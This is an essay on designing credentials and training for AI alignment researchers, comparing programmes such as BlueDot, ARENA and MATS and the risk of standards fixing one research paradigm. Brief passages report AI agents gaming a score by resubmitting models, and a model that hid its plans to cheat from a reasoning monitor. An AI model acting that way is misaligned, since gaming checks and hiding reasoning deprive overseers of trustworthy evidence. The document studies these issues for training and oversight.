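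The two studies differ in who decided what counted as success, which makes their results easier to reconcile. Chen and colleagues gave their agents a score to raise and allowed them hundreds of attempts. Kirgis and colleagues gave theirs an open question, and the agents had to decide what would answer it. This difference is a problem for anyone drafting a credential, because if two assessors can reliably agree on whether someone did a task well, a developer can often turn that agreement into an automatic score for an agent to practise against. The competencies that are easiest to certify may therefore be the first that employers no longer need people for.

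Researchers are already trying the same approach on larger models. In an early trial, Chen and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 5 write training data for an unfinished version of Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours, the resulting model scored 65% on an automated safety audit, against 72% for the version Anthropic released. Sonnet had been working to improve the model's score on that same audit, so the figure is weaker evidence than the results on unseen tests. Still, people who do iterative alignment at AI companies would recognise the task as part of their job.

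People may still need to know how to do work that they hand to an agent. MATS's interviewees found that senior engineers got much more out of AI tools than junior ones, who often accepted bad code that someone later had to rewrite. Chen and colleagues caught their agents cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In 26 of these, the agent resubmitted the same model to try for a higher score by chance. Someone who understands sampling error would know why that can work and how to prevent it.

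*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) describes mistakes that are much harder to catch. It argues that alignment research includes vague tasks that people cannot supervise well, so agents could produce convincing work with serious errors that neither people nor other agents notice, even if the agents are not deceptive. Developers would then be confident in a system they had failed to align. The success of Chen's agents on well-measured failures is little evidence against this argument.

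A framework written now should therefore put more weight on checking research than on doing it. "Write code for training experiments" might become "Identify errors in AI-written experiment code", which requires the same programming knowledge. Building good tests also becomes more valuable when agents will work hard to score well on them. Chen and colleagues expect people to choose or build the tests while agents search for methods.

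Kirgis's study could be the basis for an exam. The AI reviewers found many of the faults that the human experts later found, but they listed the fatal ones alongside dozens of minor complaints, and the agents gave them all similar weight. An examiner could give candidates one of these papers with its list of faults and ask which should prevent publication. The original authors' reviews would serve as the answer key. The exam would test a small and useful part of research taste, but only on questions that some expert has already answered.

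## Whether alignment courses build research skill

A competency framework for alignment researchers could list anything from ordinary programming to research taste. Existing training programmes roughly divide these skills between courses, which teach techniques through reading and exercises, and mentors, who try to pass on judgement while newcomers do their own research.

### Taught courses

BlueDot Impact, a London nonprofit, runs free online courses in AI safety and related subjects. Its *Technical AI Safety* course takes 30 hours, over six days or six weeks. In each unit, students read and write for two to three hours, then discuss the material on a two-hour video call with about eight others and an AI safety expert. After the course, students who can program may apply for a 30-hour Project Sprint, in which they make a small contribution to safety research with weekly mentoring. BlueDot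 Impact also issues completion certificates that students can share publicly, so the field already has a simple credential.

ARENA, the Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator, is a full-time programme in London for people who already program well. Its eighth run lasted five weeks, in May and June 2026. Students code in pairs, with help from teaching assistants. They build GPT-2, an early language model, from scratch and replicate results from important interpretability papers. Later they implement RLHF and design evaluations. Most of this work has a known answer, and students carry out a project of their own only in the last week.

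People studying alone can use the AI Safety Atlas, a textbook from the French Centre pour la Sécurité de l'IA. The course directory *Self-study* describes it as a systematic map of AI safety in which each concept builds on earlier ones. Textbooks have no admissions or attendance records, so it is hard to find out what their readers go on to do.

Universities offer courses too. In Windows on Theory's *AI Safety Course Intro Blog* (2025), Boaz Barak wrote that he planned to focus his Harvard graduate course on measurement and scale. He argued that researchers can usually improve on an objective once they can measure it, but that safety is hard to measure because it may depend on a system's worst behaviour or on interactions among many components. MAIA, an MIT student group, runs an eight-week reading course, *AI Safety Fundamentals* (2026), with no work outside the weekly meetings.

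### What two syllabuses share

BlueDot and ARENA teach in such different ways that a subject they both include is a good candidate for a common syllabus.

| Subject | BlueDot | ARENA |
|---|---|---|
| Neural network basics | Students learn these beforehand, if necessary in a two-hour course | An optional week of exercises |
| RLHF | Reading and discussion | Students implement it |
| Interpretability | Reading and discussion | A week of exercises, including replications |
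| Evaluations | Reading, including how AI companies test for safety | A week of designing and building them |
| AI control | Reading and discussion | Exercises within the evaluations week |
| Scalable oversight (supervising AI on work that people cannot fully check) | Reading and discussion | Students asked for more of it |
| Agent foundations | Not listed | Not listed |

BlueDot and ARENA both cover RLHF, interpretability, evaluations and control. A BlueDot student should be able to explain how RLHF works, while an ARENA student should have implemented it. Anyone designing a certificate would have to decide which to require. The overlap is weaker evidence of agreement than it looks, because BlueDot advertises its course as preparation for fellowships and programmes that include ARENA, which gives it a reason to teach similar material.

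The MIT group has separate sessions on outer alignment, which asks whether the goal developers specify is the one they intend, and inner alignment, which asks whether the trained model really pursues that goal. It puts RLHF under outer alignment. BlueDot instead organises its units around what researchers do, such as training safer models and detecting danger. An examiner could ask students from both courses how RLHF works, but the students might give different answers about which problem it is supposed to solve.

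Even a good syllabus needs frequent revision. ARENA recently added material on control and on several interpretability techniques, and warns that a leading technique can become obsolete within months. Its students also found gaps in the evaluations week, and some wanted clearer guidance on what separates a strong evaluation from a weak one, including baselines and statistical significance. A competency framework could help course designers even if they used it only as a checklist.

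### Supervised research at MATS

MATS, a fellowship run by MATS Research, consists mainly of research. Fellows work full time for 12 weeks, usually in Berkeley or London, each on a project developed with a mentor. According to MATS's *Frequently asked questions*, fellows can expect at least an hour a week with their mentor. Most also meet weekly with a research manager, who helps with planning and stalled projects. MATS also holds workshops and seminars, but the main products are a research plan, traditionally due halfway through, and a presentation at the end.

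MATS (2026) reports that about three quarters of fellows continue for another six to twelve months. To continue, they need their mentor's endorsement and a good double-blind review of their earlier work. MATS then expects them to work with much more autonomy.

MATS has taught formal courses alongside fellows' research. MATS's *Winter 2024* describes replacing one of them, Alignment 201, with a curriculum on AI strategy that focused on the main disagreements about safety. Fellows probably learn most of their research techniques before they arrive or while working on their projects.

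### Completion, ratings, publications and jobs

Completion rates depend heavily on the format. In BlueDot's June 2024 alignment course, 67% of participants attended the eighth session and 50% completed a project (Jones, 2024, *AI Alignment June 2024 course retrospective*). BlueDot rated 56% of the submitted projects as high quality. If everyone who completed a project submitted it, about 28% of participants produced a high-quality one, up from about 15% in the course three months earlier. ARENA students study full-time in London for five weeks, and 26 of the 27 who started the program completed it.

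ARENA asked its students to rate their own skills out of ten before and after the programme. The average rose from 3.7 to 7.3 for evaluations and from 3.0 to 6.0 for reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. Ratings often rose more for specific tasks, such as implementing RLHF, which went from 4.6 to 8.5. But self-ratings measure confidence at least as much as skill. When ARENA asked students whether their first ratings had been accurate, most thought so, but a significant minority said they had underestimated themselves. A short practical test at the start and end would be much better evidence, and ARENA already gives applicants a coding test.

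MATS relies more on mentors' ratings. MATS reports that in the winter of 2023–24, mentors thought 77% of the scholars they evaluated could publish a paper at a top conference and 41% could get a job offer from an AI safety team. In another cohort, according to MATS Research, mentors rated their enthusiasm for the scholar's research continuing at seven out of ten or higher for 94% of scholars. Mentors know the work well, but they have spent months mentoring these scholars and have no untrained group to compare them with.

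Mentors' scores are also poor evidence of which skills the MATS programme improved. An unsigned analysis of MATS admissions and ratings data (2026) found that a single general impression accounted for 60–70% of the variation in these scores. A mentor who liked a fellow's work tended to rate her highly on everything, including research execution and knowledge of AI safety.

Alumni have produced research. MATS (2026) counts more than 200 papers with over 12,300 citations. In MATS's 2024 survey of its first four cohorts, 68% of respondents had published alignment research during or since the programme, most often as a post on the forum LessWrong. Of the 36 scholars in the 2024 extension, 75% published something, counting forum posts and code.

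The employment figures are also high. MATS reports that 80% of alumni who finished before 2025 work directly in AI safety or security and 10% have co-founded an AI safety start-up. In the 2024 survey, 78% of respondents worked on alignment, but only 72 people, or 46% of alumni, replied. The share among all alumni could therefore have been anywhere from about 36% to about 90%, depending on how many of the others worked on alignment.

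BlueDot gives less detail. It says that hundreds of the more than 10,000 people it has trained, so fewer than 10%, now work on "making AI go well", a category much broader than alignment research. The link between course and job is weaker still for ARENA. Six of the 26 students had a full-time AI safety job lined up when they finished, but all six had secured it before the course began. Another two entered hiring processes as a result of attending.

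### Why successful alumni are weak evidence

These programmes choose people who were likely to do well anyway. In 2026, 27 of ARENA's 571 applicants started the programme, and MATS offered places to about 120 of some 2,200 applicants that summer. Nearly half of ARENA's students had or were pursuing a doctorate, and eight were already in AI safety jobs or fellowships. ARENA's selection criteria include how likely someone is to pursue AI safety work, so a high share of alumni in such work partly reflects who was admitted.

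Some people would have carried on without the programme. In one MATS cohort, where scholars could give more than one answer, 50% said they might otherwise have spent the summer on independent research, and 46% said they might have built their skills alone. Several programmes can also count the same person as a success, since someone may take BlueDot's course, then ARENA, then MATS, before a company hires them.

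The audit *Do AI safety talent programmes work?* found no study of what would have happened without the programmes. The researcher Chris Clay had collected more than 600 alumni profiles from nine fellowships, and in January 2024 he publicly asked someone to investigate. The audit found no sign that anyone had. It praised MATS for its transparency but noted that its alumni survey had no comparison group. The survey's most favourable figure, that 78% of respondents said their publication would not have happened without MATS, combines those who answered "probably" with those who answered "possibly".

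A programme can also help people get jobs without making them better researchers. When MATS asked alumni in 2025 how it had helped them, 32 named research or technical skill, 30 a stronger résumé, 24 professional connections and 21 a reference from their mentor. So MATS already works partly as a credential for many of them. The survey was voluntary and probably attracted the more successful and engaged alumni.

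Selection could explain much of fellows' success even if programmes are bad at predicting which fellows will do best. MATS's *What application features predict mentor-eval scores?* compares applications with mentors' later ratings in three cohorts. Information from the application explained 8%, 34% and 26% of the variation in ratings. But mentors rated only the people who got in, so these figures don't measure how fellows compare with the applicants MATS rejected, who may have been much weaker as a group.

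In the same data, fellows' scores on a standard coding test predicted whether MATS would admit them but had almost no correlation with mentors' later ratings. Grades for research plans did little better. MATS's *Is SRP/FRP a useful program-quality signal?* reports correlations with mentors' ratings of 0.23, 0.11 and 0.06 in successive cohorts, on a scale where 1 means that two rankings agree perfectly and 0 means that they are unrelated. The correlations with later publications were close to zero. A certification body would therefore need to find out whether coding tests and graded research plans predict good research before relying on them.

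### How to measure what a programme adds

Comparing applicants just above and just below an admission cut-off can separate the effects of training from those of selection. If a programme admits everyone who scores at least 70, applicants who score 69 and 70 are probably almost equally able. A jump in later success at 70 would then be good evidence that the programme had an effect.

MATS used a composite score to choose about 600 finalists in 2026, but mentors then made their own choices and almost never picked the finalists with the lowest scores. Comparing applicants just above and below the finalist cut-off therefore wouldn't measure the training's effect, because hardly anyone in either group attended. Comparing applicants who narrowly received an offer with those on the waiting list is more promising, although each mentor or group of mentors makes these decisions separately and uses judgement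 as well as scores.

Drawing lots among borderline applicants avoids this problem. Suppose MATS gave 80 of its 120 places to the strongest applicants and drew lots for the other 40 among 100 borderline applicants. It had 63 people on its waiting list in 2026, so it could find 100 borderline applicants. The results below are invented.

| Group | People | In AI safety two years later | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
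| Clear favourites, all admitted | 80 | 72 | 90% |
| Borderline, won a place | 40 | 24 | 60% |
| Borderline, lost the draw | 60 | 27 | 45% |

MATS could truthfully announce that 96 of its 120 alumni, or 80%, worked in AI safety. But the best estimate of its effect on borderline applicants would be much smaller:

60% − 45% = 15 percentage points.

If the winners had the same chance as the losers of reaching AI safety without MATS, 18 of the 40 would have done so anyway. On that assumption, the programme made the difference for about six of them.

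One cohort would not be enough to establish even that. The standard error of the difference is

√(0.60 × 0.40 ÷ 40 + 0.45 × 0.55 ÷ 60) ≈ 0.10,

which gives a 95% confidence interval from about −5 to 35 points. With four cohorts and the same rates, the interval would narrow to between 5 and 25 points. MATS would have to keep in touch with the losers as carefully as with its alumni. It should also leave them in the losing group if they apply again and get in, because otherwise the most persistent people would move from one side of the comparison to the other.

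The lottery would not measure how much MATS helps the 80 favourites, who might gain more from it or might hardly need it. Mentors may also dislike being assigned a fellow by chance. MATS could reduce this problem by holding a separate draw for each mentor, among only the applicants that mentor would be willing to supervise.

Comparing jobs also wouldn't show whether fellows had become better researchers or just had better references. To find out, MATS could pay winners and losers to do the same small research project a year later, and ask researchers from several agendas to grade the results without knowing who had attended.

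Other organisations have tested professional training in this way. The British government's Evaluation Task Force runs a course that prepares civil service analysts to teach their colleagues about evaluation. The *Evaluation Academy final evaluation report* describes randomly assigning people to the course or a waiting list, then comparing their confidence, professional networks and knowledge. People on the waiting list eventually take the course too, which makes the design fairer but means it can only measure short-term effects. BlueDot could probably do the same easily, because it runs the same course repeatedly for many small groups.

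### Harry Collins and the TEA laser

Research skill may also be hard to teach in a course because researchers can't write all of it down. The sociologist Harry Collins found an example in the early 1970s, when British laboratories were trying to copy the TEA laser, a pulsed carbon dioxide laser that works at atmospheric pressure. A Canadian defence laboratory had recently announced the device. The British groups employed trained physicists and could work from published descriptions.

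In *The TEA Set*, Collins (1974) reported that no research group built a working laser from written accounts alone. Every group that succeeded had been in contact with people who had already built one. Talking to a go-between who knew about the laser but had never made it work was not enough, and some groups failed even with help from successful builders.

Collins later explained one of the reasons in his book *Changing Order*. The laser would not work if the wires between certain parts were too long. Circuit diagrams didn't give the length, and at first the builders did not know it mattered. A physicist who visited a working laser could copy its layout, short wires included, without understanding why it worked. This is one form of tacit knowledge, which is know-how that people have not put into words.

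In the older collection *Interviews on Improving the AI Safety Pipeline*, Evan Hubinger, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, thought the hardest part of training newcomers was giving them a working picture of AI and its risks. He thought the easiest way to get one was to copy it from another person. Reading was not enough, he said, because a learner needs to be able to test the picture by asking questions. In the 2024 survey of MATS alumni, 72% said their mentor was the most valuable part of the programme or a significant part of its value, and 82% said the same of their peers.

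The laser study is strong evidence that written instructions can leave out something essential, but it covers one device and a few laboratories. Some of the scientists withheld information from rivals, so part of what was missing could have been written down. Once people knew that wire length mattered, they could add that to the instructions. Courses can put tacit knowledge into writing in the same way, as ARENA does when it turns a recent interpretability paper into exercises.

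Newcomers to alignment also have less evidence that their mentors' methods work than people learning to build TEA lasers had. A visitor to a laser lab knew that the laser worked, but nobody has yet shown how to align a much more capable AI system. A mentor who has published good experiments can teach a newcomer how to run them, but neither can be sure that the mentor's way of choosing problems is worth copying.

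### Leaving mentors time for research

Defenders of courses can accept nearly all of this. The British physicists understood electronics and gases before they visited anyone, and a visitor without that training would have learned little from looking at the laser. Courses can teach the equivalent background in alignment, so mentors don't have to teach it themselves.

Mentors' time is scarce. A fellow who meets her mentor for an hour a week over 12 weeks, and spends the first three meetings getting help with basic training code, has used a quarter of that time. ARENA's students estimated that they would have needed 9.6 weeks to learn its four weeks of taught material on their own. They thought the course saved the most time in reinforcement learning, where one week of teaching would have taken them 3.3 weeks, and almost none in evaluations, where it would have taken 1.3 weeks. These are guesses,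 since the students had not tried learning the material on their own. One student thought the main benefit was the structure and motivation to do the work at all, rather than learning it much faster.

Hubinger's mentoring scheme, from which MATS grew, combined the two approaches. He recruited 14 people who had taken an introductory AI safety course, gave them shared readings for a few months, and talked with each of them for half an hour a week. He then kept half of them, who attempted an open research problem while he met with each for an hour a week. Each stage took about seven hours of his week. Without the course and the readings, he would have had to spend much more of that time on introductory material.

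The better courses also include some of the contact that Collins thought essential. ARENA's students work alongside each other and teaching assistants who know the field, and many said pair programming taught them skills that were not in the curriculum. Collins's go-betweens could describe the laser but could not pass on the skill of building one, and a teacher who has only read about interpretability may have the same limitation. Course standards should therefore cover who teaches as well as the syllabus.

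MATS could test how much preparation helps without turning anyone away. It could offer a short engineering course to a randomly chosen half of its incoming fellows, then ask mentors to record how much of each weekly meeting they spend on basic technique. If the course works as its defenders expect, mentors would spend more of their meetings with fellows who took it deciding which experiment to run next.

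## Whether shared standards would fix one approach too early

Funders have a good reason to agree on what a shared course should cover if it would save mentors time. But alignment research has competing agendas, and that agreement could decide which of them get new people. The ossification that the National Research Council's committee worried about could affect the whole field before anyone knows which approach works.

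### How a standard can reinforce itself

A certification body bases its exam on a survey of people already in the field. Teachers then cover what the exam tests, and employers and funders prefer candidates who passed it. When the body repeats its survey a few years later, many respondents have their jobs or funding partly because they passed the first exam. They describe the work they were selected for, so the next exam gives that work more weight.

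An invented example shows how quickly an exam could favor the more common approach. Suppose 60% of alignment researchers run experiments on models and 40% work on theory, and both the exam questions and the applicants are split in the same proportions. Each applicant knows mainly her own part of the exam, so an experimenter has a 60% chance of passing and a theorist 40%. Of 100 applicants, 36 experimenters and 16 theorists pass, which makes experimenters 69% of the successful candidates.

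| Share of experimenters in the field | First survey | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only newly certified people answer the next survey | 60% | 69% | 84% | 96% |
| Half the respondents are newly certified, and half have the same mix as in the last survey | 60% | 65% | 71% | 78% |
| The exam always gives each approach half the questions | 60% | 60% | 60% | 60% |

The first row is extreme, because researchers don't all leave after one survey. The second is more realistic, and would also fit a field where employers fill half their jobs without asking about the exam. With a survey every three years, like ISC2's, it would take nine years to reach the last column. Theorists would lose nearly half their share in that time, even though nobody had learned anything about whether theory was useful.

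The CISSP's exam weights barely moved in its last revision, but that doesn't rule out the possibility that shared standards fix one approach too early. The job may have hardly changed, or people who had passed the earlier exam may have been describing the job they studied for.

### Where alignment already works this way

Alignment research has no certification, but employers and training programmes can still influence what people study. MATS Research asks hiring managers which skills they are short of and can adjust its training in response. BlueDot Impact presents its course as preparation for programmes such as ARENA, so what ARENA expects of applicants can affect what beginners study.

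Newcomers also respond to requirements that nobody has formally set. Conjecture, a London AI company, wrote in *How to Diversify Conceptual Alignment* that many people believed they needed a machine learning background, or a mastery of mathematics and philosophy, before they could contribute. Conjecture thought a lot of good conceptual work used only basic mathematics and philosophy. Anyone who started alone on an unusual idea would still have trouble getting feedback, because researchers mostly got it by asking other researchers they knew.

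The evidence is strongest for the step where employers and programmes select people. *My reflections on doing a research fellowship* reports that being able to call yourself a fellow of a known programme gives you access to experts who would otherwise be hard to reach. *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?* reports that over 10% of the fellows in Chris Clay's collection of more than 600 alumni profiles had gone on to do another fellowship. Some of them would have been admitted to the second programme anyway, so the figure doesn't measure how much the first one helped.

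Selecting people by their publications can also favour one approach. *Report and retrospective on the Dovetail fellowship* explains that the fellowship had produced no papers because it had no results yet. Its author had seen comparable programmes produce papers, but thought these came mostly from projects with an experimental core, where researchers can train a model to test a hypothesis. A funder who counted papers after three months would therefore favour experiments over theory, perhaps without intending to.

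There is much less evidence about whether the people selected go on to define the job for others. Mentors at MATS also choose their own fellows, which protects against fixing one approach too early in a way that an exam would not. A mentor who works on agent foundations can choose someone who wants to do the same, whatever the other mentors think. A credential that every employer required would replace many separate judgements with one.

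### The argument against choosing a paradigm now

Some alignment researchers want the field to have a shared paradigm, because it would then be easier to tell what a result means and whether it is progress. In complexity theory, for example, a trained reader can usually see where a new result fits without knowing who wrote it, whereas a reader of alignment research often has to know which school of thought the author belongs to.

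The argument against rushing starts from the idea that the field aims to make AIs well-behaved. Both "AIs" and "well-behaved" are vague, and researchers have to define them more precisely before they can solve anything. One researcher might take the AI to be a language model that answers questions, and good behaviour to mean giving the answers a thoughtful person would give after long reflection. Another might study an agent that acts in a world it is part of, and want it to reason sensibly about mathematical facts it has not had time to work out. A solution for the first case may be useless for the second.

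A field could try to establish a single paradigm by fixing both terms and requiring everyone to work within them. Researchers would have clear puzzles, but they would stop asking whether they were working on the right problem. Researchers are still particularly unsure what "well-behaved" should mean.

The field could instead unite around a theory of some basic idea, such as agency, and hope that understanding it will lead to a solution. But a science's first paradigm is often poorly suited to the questions that later scientists consider fundamental, and replacing it can take decades. Staking the whole field on one such theory is risky if powerful AI may arrive soon.

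People who make this argument are happy for several paradigms to coexist. They want researchers to state which AIs and what kind of good behaviour they are assuming, so that others can see where two proposals really disagree. Critics have asked whether anyone is pushing for a single paradigm, since most people who call alignment preparadigmatic are only complaining that it is confusing. That criticism was fair in a debate about research agendas, but it is weaker when applied to certification, because whoever writes the answer key has to choose which AIs and what kind of good behaviour to assume, and every candidate must accept those choices for the length of the exam.

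Other researchers have proposed that the field instead aim to become good at creating paradigms, noticing when they fail and replacing them. One objection is that paradigms get replaced anyway, because their weaknesses become obvious once people use them. But researchers who have built careers on a paradigm may be slow to give it up, and alignment researchers may not have time to wait for them.

To replace a paradigm, researchers need ways to judge each other's work while they still disagree about foundations. Proposals include long reviews of individual papers and several rounds of published replies between critics and authors. Giving researchers a single score or ranking is more controversial, because opponents expect people to chase the score and follow the crowd instead of making up their own minds. A credential carries the same risk, especially if employers use it instead of reading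 a candidate's work.

### Zollman's model of two methods

Kevin Zollman, a philosopher of science, used a mathematical model to study how a group of careful scientists can agree too soon. In the simpler of its two versions, each scientist repeatedly chooses between two methods. Everyone knows that method A succeeds half the time. Method B is new and succeeds 50.1% of the time, but the scientists know only that its rate is either 50.1% or 49.9%.

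Each scientist starts with a random degree of belief that B is the better method. If her belief is above 0.5 she uses B, and otherwise she uses A. In every round she tries her chosen method 1,000 times, shares the result with the colleagues she is connected to, and updates her belief by Bayes' rule. For this model, the rule is:

new odds that B is better = old odds × (0.501 ÷ 0.499)^(successes − failures)

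Everyone already knows how well method A works, so results from A don't change anyone's estimate of which method is better. If every scientist switches to A, nobody produces more evidence about method B, and the group stays with A for good even though B is better.

Suppose six scientists form a ring, and every second one uses B. Each of these three thinks there is a 52% chance that B is better. In the first round, two of them get exactly 500 successes in 1,000 trials, which leaves the odds unchanged. The third gets 480 successes. A result that bad happens about one time in ten even though B is better.

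If all six share their results, each of the three B users multiplies her odds by about 0.85. Her belief falls from 0.52 to 0.48, so all three switch to A and nobody uses B any more. If each scientist hears only from her two neighbours in the ring, the unlucky scientist still switches to A. The other two B users never see her result, because their neighbours are all using A. They continue with B and have another chance to find out that it is better.

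Zollman ran the model many times with groups of three to ten scientists. Groups that shared everything agreed sooner, but they were more likely to agree on the worse method. He concluded that a group benefits from transient diversity, meaning its members pursue different methods long enough to test them properly and then agree. Stubborn scientists can also preserve diversity, because a single bad result doesn't change their minds. A group whose members are both stubborn and poorly connected may never agree at all.

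### The ulcer example

Zollman illustrated the model with peptic ulcers. In 1954 the gastroenterologist Eddy Palmer reported that he had examined stomach tissue from more than 1,000 people and found no bacteria living there. In Zollman's account, most researchers then gave up the idea that bacteria caused ulcers and concentrated on stomach acid. But Palmer had used a stain that doesn't show the relevant bacteria well. In the 1980s Robin Warren and Barry Marshall showed that a bacterium was the main cause. Zollman thought researchers might have found the answer sooner if fewer of them had read or believed Palmer's study.

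The history is doubtful, however. In *Rethinking the history of peptic ulcer disease*, Radomski, Šešelja and Naumann (2021) searched English-language articles from the ten years before Palmer's study and found hardly anyone still working on the bacterial hypothesis. Early researchers had blamed the wrong microbes, and others could not replicate their results. Surgeons had developed a fairly effective operation that reduced acid by cutting a nerve. Doctors were also considering several causes at once, including stress, so they did not face the simple choice in Zollman's model.

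Radomski and colleagues doubt that historians can easily find a better example. When many people read a flawed study, more people can notice the flaw, and a controversy usually follows. An earlier paper that Palmer cited had warned about the staining method.

Their version of the history may be more relevant to alignment than Zollman's. Acid treatments helped patients, so the working assumption became that treatment should reduce acid, even though nobody had settled what caused ulcers. Training on human ratings likewise visibly improves the behaviour of today's models. An employer could reasonably want people who are good at this kind of training, and a certification body could reasonably test for that skill, even if neither had evidence that the method will work on much more capable systems.

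### When sharing less helps

Rosenstock, O’Connor and Bruner (*In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?*, 2016) reran Zollman's models under a wider range of conditions and found that telling scientists to share less, as his result might seem to recommend, is usually bad advice. They compared groups that shared everything with groups arranged in a ring. When they raised the better method's success rate from 50.1% to 51%, the ring's advantage in a group of six fell to about two percentage points, and at 53% it was effectively zero.

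The advantage also shrank in larger groups. With 100 scientists and Zollman's original success rates, groups that shared everything chose the better method 99.12% of the time, after an average of 20 rounds. Rings chose it every time, but needed an average of 1,977 rounds. Sharing less therefore helps mainly when there are few scientists, each collects little data at a time, and the two methods are almost equally good.

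Other versions of the model give the opposite result. If scientists sometimes try the method they think is worse, groups that share more can do better. Rosenstock and colleagues add that a real research community can rarely tell in advance which version it resembles, because it would need to know how much better one method is than the other. They recommend collecting more data, or getting people to explore methods they think are worse, before restricting communication.

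Parts of alignment research look like the difficult case, since many agendas have fewer than ten people and theorists in particular get little data. But the model is a poor basis for predicting how alignment research will go, because even its unlucky scientist can count her successes. Alignment researchers often disagree about whether a result is a success, and nobody can count successes on systems that don't exist yet.

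One part of Zollman's argument holds up despite the criticism. Rosenstock and colleagues found that groups needed some temporary disagreement to choose well, however they shared results. A common syllabus could remove that disagreement by giving everyone similar starting beliefs. If a course convinced all six scientists that A was probably better, they would all use A from the first round. Nobody would ever get a result from B, so how they shared their data would make no difference.

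Wu and O'Connor (2022) point out in *How Should We Promote Transient Diversity in Science?* that the mechanisms that keep scientists working on different theories can also do harm, by delaying agreement on a successful theory. If someone found a reliable way to align AI systems, a credential that made every new researcher learn it quickly would be very useful.

### Kuhn's case for commitment

Kuhn thought a shared paradigm also helps scientists find its faults. Researchers who have one can build precise instruments and know what result to expect, so they are much more likely to recognise a result that doesn't fit. In Kuhn's account, a paradigm falls into crisis only after serious failures have accumulated in the work of people who believed in it.

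For alignment, this is a good argument for teaching a method thoroughly. Someone who has built many probes will notice an odd result that someone with a week's experience would blame on a bug. A course that spent one week on each of a dozen agendas might produce people who could discuss them all but couldn't find their faults.

Kuhn argued that if all scientists chose between theories by one shared rule, they would all switch at the same moment, and nobody would be left to develop the alternative. A new theory needs some people working on it while others still defend the old one. The Leyden jar, for example, came from people committed to the fluid theory of electricity, but researchers who rejected that theory also found it useful.

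A certificate in one agenda's methods fits this picture well because it lets some researchers commit deeply to that agenda without requiring others to do so. An exam for all alignment researchers would be closer to the shared rule Kuhn objected to.

### Two programmes meant to widen the field

If the field is already narrowing, funders can try to widen it. In 2022, Conjecture ran a three-month programme in London called Refine for people who wanted to develop their own approaches to alignment. It looked for resourceful people who thought in ways that were unusual in the field, and hoped they would leave with radically different research agendas.

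According to Conjecture's *What I Learned Running Refine* (2022), none of the five participants produced an approach to alignment that was radically different from existing ones. Two were pursuing their own, less radical ideas. A third was still working out an idea, another had found a neglected way to help the field grow, and the fifth wanted more training before working directly on alignment.

The organiser thought one cause was where Refine had advertised. It had used websites and chat groups for effective altruists and rationalists, communities that many alignment researchers already belonged to, so the applicants were alike in many ways, and linguists or sociologists were unlikely to apply. Participants also spent much of their time discussing the organiser's ideas. An early overview of existing research and more practice at finding flaws in theories might have helped them more.

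Refine's participants all said they would highly recommend it, and they published about 25 posts on the Alignment Forum, a site for alignment research. Three months is very little time to invent a research agenda. But Conjecture planned no second cohort, partly because Refine's organiser had come to doubt its aim. He thought that training people to find new directions left the hard question of what would solve alignment to somebody else.

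PIBBSS (Principles of Intelligent Behavior in Biological and Social Systems) has lasted longer. It pairs researchers from fields such as neuroscience, economics and evolutionary biology with alignment mentors for three months. Its 2024 programme in London had 12 fellows. One, a biomedical researcher, found that the features sparse autoencoders produce tend to occur together, though researchers might have expected them to be independent. Another, a mathematics professor from Toronto, worked on a theory of how neural networks learn.

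Six of the eight mentors who rated their projects' outcomes gave them at least seven out of ten. The mentors were rating their own fellows, and there was no comparison group. One mentor praised a fellow's work as a 70th-percentile paper in interpretability. The mentor was judging the work against an existing research agenda, which would be an odd way to judge a new one.

PIBBSS also reported that its 2024 projects dealt more with current machine learning than its 2023 projects did. At least half were about language models or tools for studying them. PIBBSS planned to balance technical and theoretical work better in later cohorts. Fellows may have moved towards current models because these had become more interesting, or because such projects are easier to finish in three months. Either way, a programme meant to bring in other approaches moved towards the most common one without pressure from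 an exam.

Such programmes can still support research that larger ones may not. In *Why I funded PIBBSS*, a member of the MATS team estimates that about half of the technical research MATS supports is basic and half applied. The writer prefers that mix for the field as a whole, but supports PIBBSS because existing institutions neglect speculative research that could matter a great deal if AI turns out to be very hard to align. PIBBSS is now called Principles of Intelligence, and *Three opportunities from Principles of Intelligence* advertised another fellowship for summer 2026, with a stipend of $4,000 a month. A certification that required a machine learning portfolio from every applicant would make it harder for the organisation's fellows to find work afterwards.

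### A safety check that may not last

A standard can also become obsolete. A course designer in 2025 could have faced this risk when deciding whether to teach the practice of reading a model's written reasoning. Many models write out their steps before answering, and a person or another model can check those steps for signs of cheating or deception. In 2025 researchers from several AI companies recommended this as a safety check but warned that it was fragile. A good syllabus written that year would probably have included it, perhaps with an exercise in building a monitor.

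The check works only if a model does its important reasoning in text that people can follow. Experiments at OpenAI had already shown that a model penalised for writing about its plans to cheat could keep cheating and stop mentioning it. Developers could also build models that do more of their reasoning without writing it out. A single new model could therefore make the exercise misleading.

A certification exam might ask what to conclude when a monitor reads a model's reasoning on 1,000 tasks and finds nothing suspicious. A 2025 answer key might accept this as useful evidence of good behaviour. But if developers had trained the model to produce harmless-looking reasoning, the better answer would be that the result is very weak evidence. Someone who passed in 2025 and held a three-year certification would not be tested on that distinction until 2028.

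Faster revision would help, but AI companies release new models every few months, so even a body that revised its standards as quickly as NIST would fall behind. A drafter would do better to describe the judgement behind a technique. For example, "Skill in monitoring written reasoning" could become "Skill in testing whether a model's written reasoning affects its answers". A candidate might change a step in the reasoning and see whether the final answer changes. The revised statement would remain useful even for a model whose reasoning doesn't affect its answers, because the skill is meant to detect that.

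### Safeguards

The simplest safeguard is to test only fundamentals, as both the National Research Council's committee and its critics recommended for cybersecurity. Statistics and experimental design will outlast any particular method, and knowing them doesn't commit anyone to one research agenda. But researchers pursuing different agendas need different fundamentals. An evaluator can hardly work without statistics, while a theorist may need decision theory and mathematical logic. An exam limited to what both need would be short, and employers would learn little from it that they couldn't learn from a university transcript.

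Separate tracks would let a certification body examine researchers on their own kind of work. Each track could state what it assumes about AI systems and good behaviour, so a control researcher would not lose marks for distrusting a model that an iterative alignment researcher would trust. But funders might come to treat the list of tracks as the list of respectable agendas. An agenda with two researchers would be too small to support a track, and a new one would not have a track yet. The certification body could add an open track in which candidates submit their own research and state its assumptions, with at least one assessor from a different agenda. An open track would be slow and expensive to assess, and its marks would be less consistent.

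Expiry dates take less work, but it would be better to put them on the standard than on each holder's certification. If a certification lapses after three years but the exam hasn't changed, the holder will study the same old content again. The standard itself could lapse after, say, two years unless the certification body made a fresh case for each part of it. Techniques could have shorter dates than fundamentals. A lapsed standard would leave newcomers without a guide for a while, but that is less harmful than making everyone follow a guide that nobody believes.

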